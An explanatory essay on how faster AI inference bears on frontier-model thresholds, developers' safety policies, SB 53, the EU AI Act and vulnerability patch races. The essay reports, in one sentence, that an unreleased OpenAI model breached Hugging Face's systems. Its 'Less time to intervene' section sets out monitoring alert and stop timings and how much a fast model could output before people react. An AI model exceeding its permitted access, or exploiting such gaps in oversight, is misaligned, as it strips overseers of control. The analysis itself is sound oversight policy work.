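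| Google DeepMind | A model could replace any of its AI research teams at roughly comparable cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

In principle, faster serving alone could move a company past one of the thresholds in the last column. Suppose AI agents already do the research, and their models start generating tokens 14 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the pace of research doubles if token generation took up at least 54% of the project's time, and a fivefold gain requires 86%. If most of the time goes to training runs and experiments, no serving speed can double the pace. The calculation also assumes that the old pace matched the framework's baseline, and that finishing projects sooner speeds up progress by the same factor. Anthropic warns against the second assumption because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress.

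In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, the capability threshold that speed can most directly affect. It based the announcement on what it expects from future models rather than on what it had observed.

The cost limits can exclude fast services. If an AI researcher at standard speed costs twice as much as a person, it is within Anthropic's limit of five times the human cost. A faster service at six times the standard price would cost 12 times as much as a person and exceed the limit. This exclusion matters only if the work needs the faster service, since otherwise the standard one would already meet the threshold.

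OpenAI's framework may soon treat speed differently. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI wants the new version to better reflect the environments where its models operate, and speed could reasonably count as part of the environment.

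### What the law counts as new

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, defines a frontier model partly by the computing power used to train it. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the threshold is more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning or other material modifications. Running the same model faster does not add to this total.

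Developers also have to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A service that runs the same weights on different chips almost certainly isn't a modified model, but one that rounds the weights heavily to gain speed is harder to classify. California's technology department can recommend changes to the definition, but only the Legislature can adopt them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

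The EU AI Act takes a similar approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and it compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with both laws, bases its risk levels on what a model can do. Speed could still matter indirectly, because OpenAI has to revise its EU reports if new integrations increase a model's risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A model that becomes fast enough for telephone calls may go into products that couldn't use it before, and those integrations could require a revised report even though the speed-up alone did not.

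### Less time to intervene

A faster model gets more done before anyone can stop it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system monitoring models in its own research detects something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

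At the two speeds of GPT-5.6 Sol, a single copy could write this much in each period:

| Period | At 54 tokens/s | At 750 tokens/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35 seconds, to stop the output | 1,890 tokens | 26,250 tokens |
| 30 minutes, to issue an alert | 97,200 tokens | 1.35 million tokens |
| 1 hour, for the alert and the staff's check | 194,400 tokens | 2.7 million tokens |

The alert would have to arrive within 130 seconds to keep the fast model to 97,200 tokens. Software can keep up because OpenAI's first detectors check every token as the model produces it. A faster model needs more automatic stops or less access from the start, because people can't respond that quickly. OpenAI estimates that monitoring already adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

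The table probably overstates the danger, since an agent that has to wait for websites and programs doesn't take 14 times as many actions. Running 14 standard copies would produce as many tokens as one fast copy, so limiting a model's speed wouldn't be enough without also limiting the number of copies.

### A promise not to push the frontier

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. It had also kept the first Claude, which it trained in 2022, for safety research, and began to deploy the model only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

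These statements express two concerns. The first is about showing the world abilities that nobody else offers, which a faster version of an already public model does not do. The second is about the pace of progress. A fast service is harder to defend on that count, because it can bring the next model closer without making the current one more capable.

A faster version of the same model can advance the frontier most directly by speeding up research. OpenAI's researchers, who are building the model's successors, often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. OpenAI says that with Ultrafast, they are starting to run several rounds in one working day. It gives no measurements, and a faster model can't shorten the experiments themselves.

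Revenue and competition may matter as much. Some customers pay several times the standard price for speed, and that revenue can fund larger training runs. OpenAI advertises Ultrafast as "turning speed into a competitive advantage", and a rival that loses customers over speed has a reason to respond. This doesn't prove that fast services have sped up AI progress, since demand for capable models already gave companies the same incentives.

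On the other hand, running a model faster doesn't add to its knowledge. If the standard version can't help someone make a biological weapon, the faster version can't either. Even if both could, getting answers half a minute sooner would make little difference to a project that takes months in a laboratory.

Minutes can matter in cybersecurity, so speed helps both attackers and defenders. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects better models to strengthen defences and to enable attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale". A provider can favour defenders by choosing who gets its fastest service, as OpenAI could when it limited Ultrafast to selected customers, but the advantage lasts only until attackers can get an equally fast model elsewhere.

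Anthropic's current policy makes its restraint depend on its competitors. The policy's first version committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

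The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development and release as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The speed at which Anthropic serves its models matters to this commitment only if it helps a model cross the threshold.

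### A slow model joins a phone call

The traveller who asked a voice assistant about a connecting flight would wait about 11 seconds with the background model at standard speed, and less than two seconds on the fast service. The fast service does not advance the frontier under the unlimited-time definition, because the model could already answer the question at standard speed. It does under the deadline definition if no other voice system could answer as well within two seconds.

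Speeding up a model can greatly improve one company's system without moving the frontier much. Thinking Machines Lab's voice model reasons much better with its slower background model than alone, so the company's system would improve a great deal if the background model could answer without a noticeable wait. But OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.0 already does as well on spoken reasoning as those two models together, with a published delay of about 1.6 seconds at a similar setting. If that delay also held for hard questions, which is doubtful, a faster background model would hardly move the frontier at two seconds.

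### A fast model that knows less

Codex-Spark is less capable than the larger model it came from, so it did not advance the frontier of what models can do with unlimited time. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, it reached similar accuracy in two to three minutes instead of 15 to 17. Spark could therefore finish a typical task within five minutes, which the larger model could not, so it advanced the frontier for work with that deadline.

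This is awkward for anyone who uses "frontier model" to mean the most capable one. Rules based on capability or training compute can also miss a small, fast model that beats a much more capable one when response time matters, as Jev beat GPT-6.1 Sol in live games. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation, but it doesn't mention speed as a reason.

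### The race to patch PHP

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were fixed.

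Only the deadline definition captures what they feared. An attack is worthless if it is ready only after every site has installed the fix, however capable the model that wrote it. Suppose that once a fix is public, an attacker needs ten hours of model time and two hours of testing to turn it into an attack, while a typical site takes 48 hours to install the fix. The site is exposed for 36 hours. If the attacker's model runs 14 times as fast, the attack is ready after 2.7 hours and the exposure grows to about 45 hours. The site's owner can't shorten the 48 hours in the same way, because most of that time goes to noticing the fix, testing it and finding a time to install it.

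Before a fix is public, speed can favour the defenders, because a quicker audit or repair helps if attackers are close to finding the same flaw. But much of the search for flaws doesn't need a fast model, since many slower copies can each examine a different part of the code.

SC Media UK reported on October 26 that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. Five days is far longer than the 2.7 hours in the example, so having a working attack was evidently not enough for one to spread widely. Defenders could also respond without writing code faster. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, for example, temporarily limited access to their sites. Nobody compared attackers using fast models with attackers using slow ones, so the episode can't show how much inference speed mattered.
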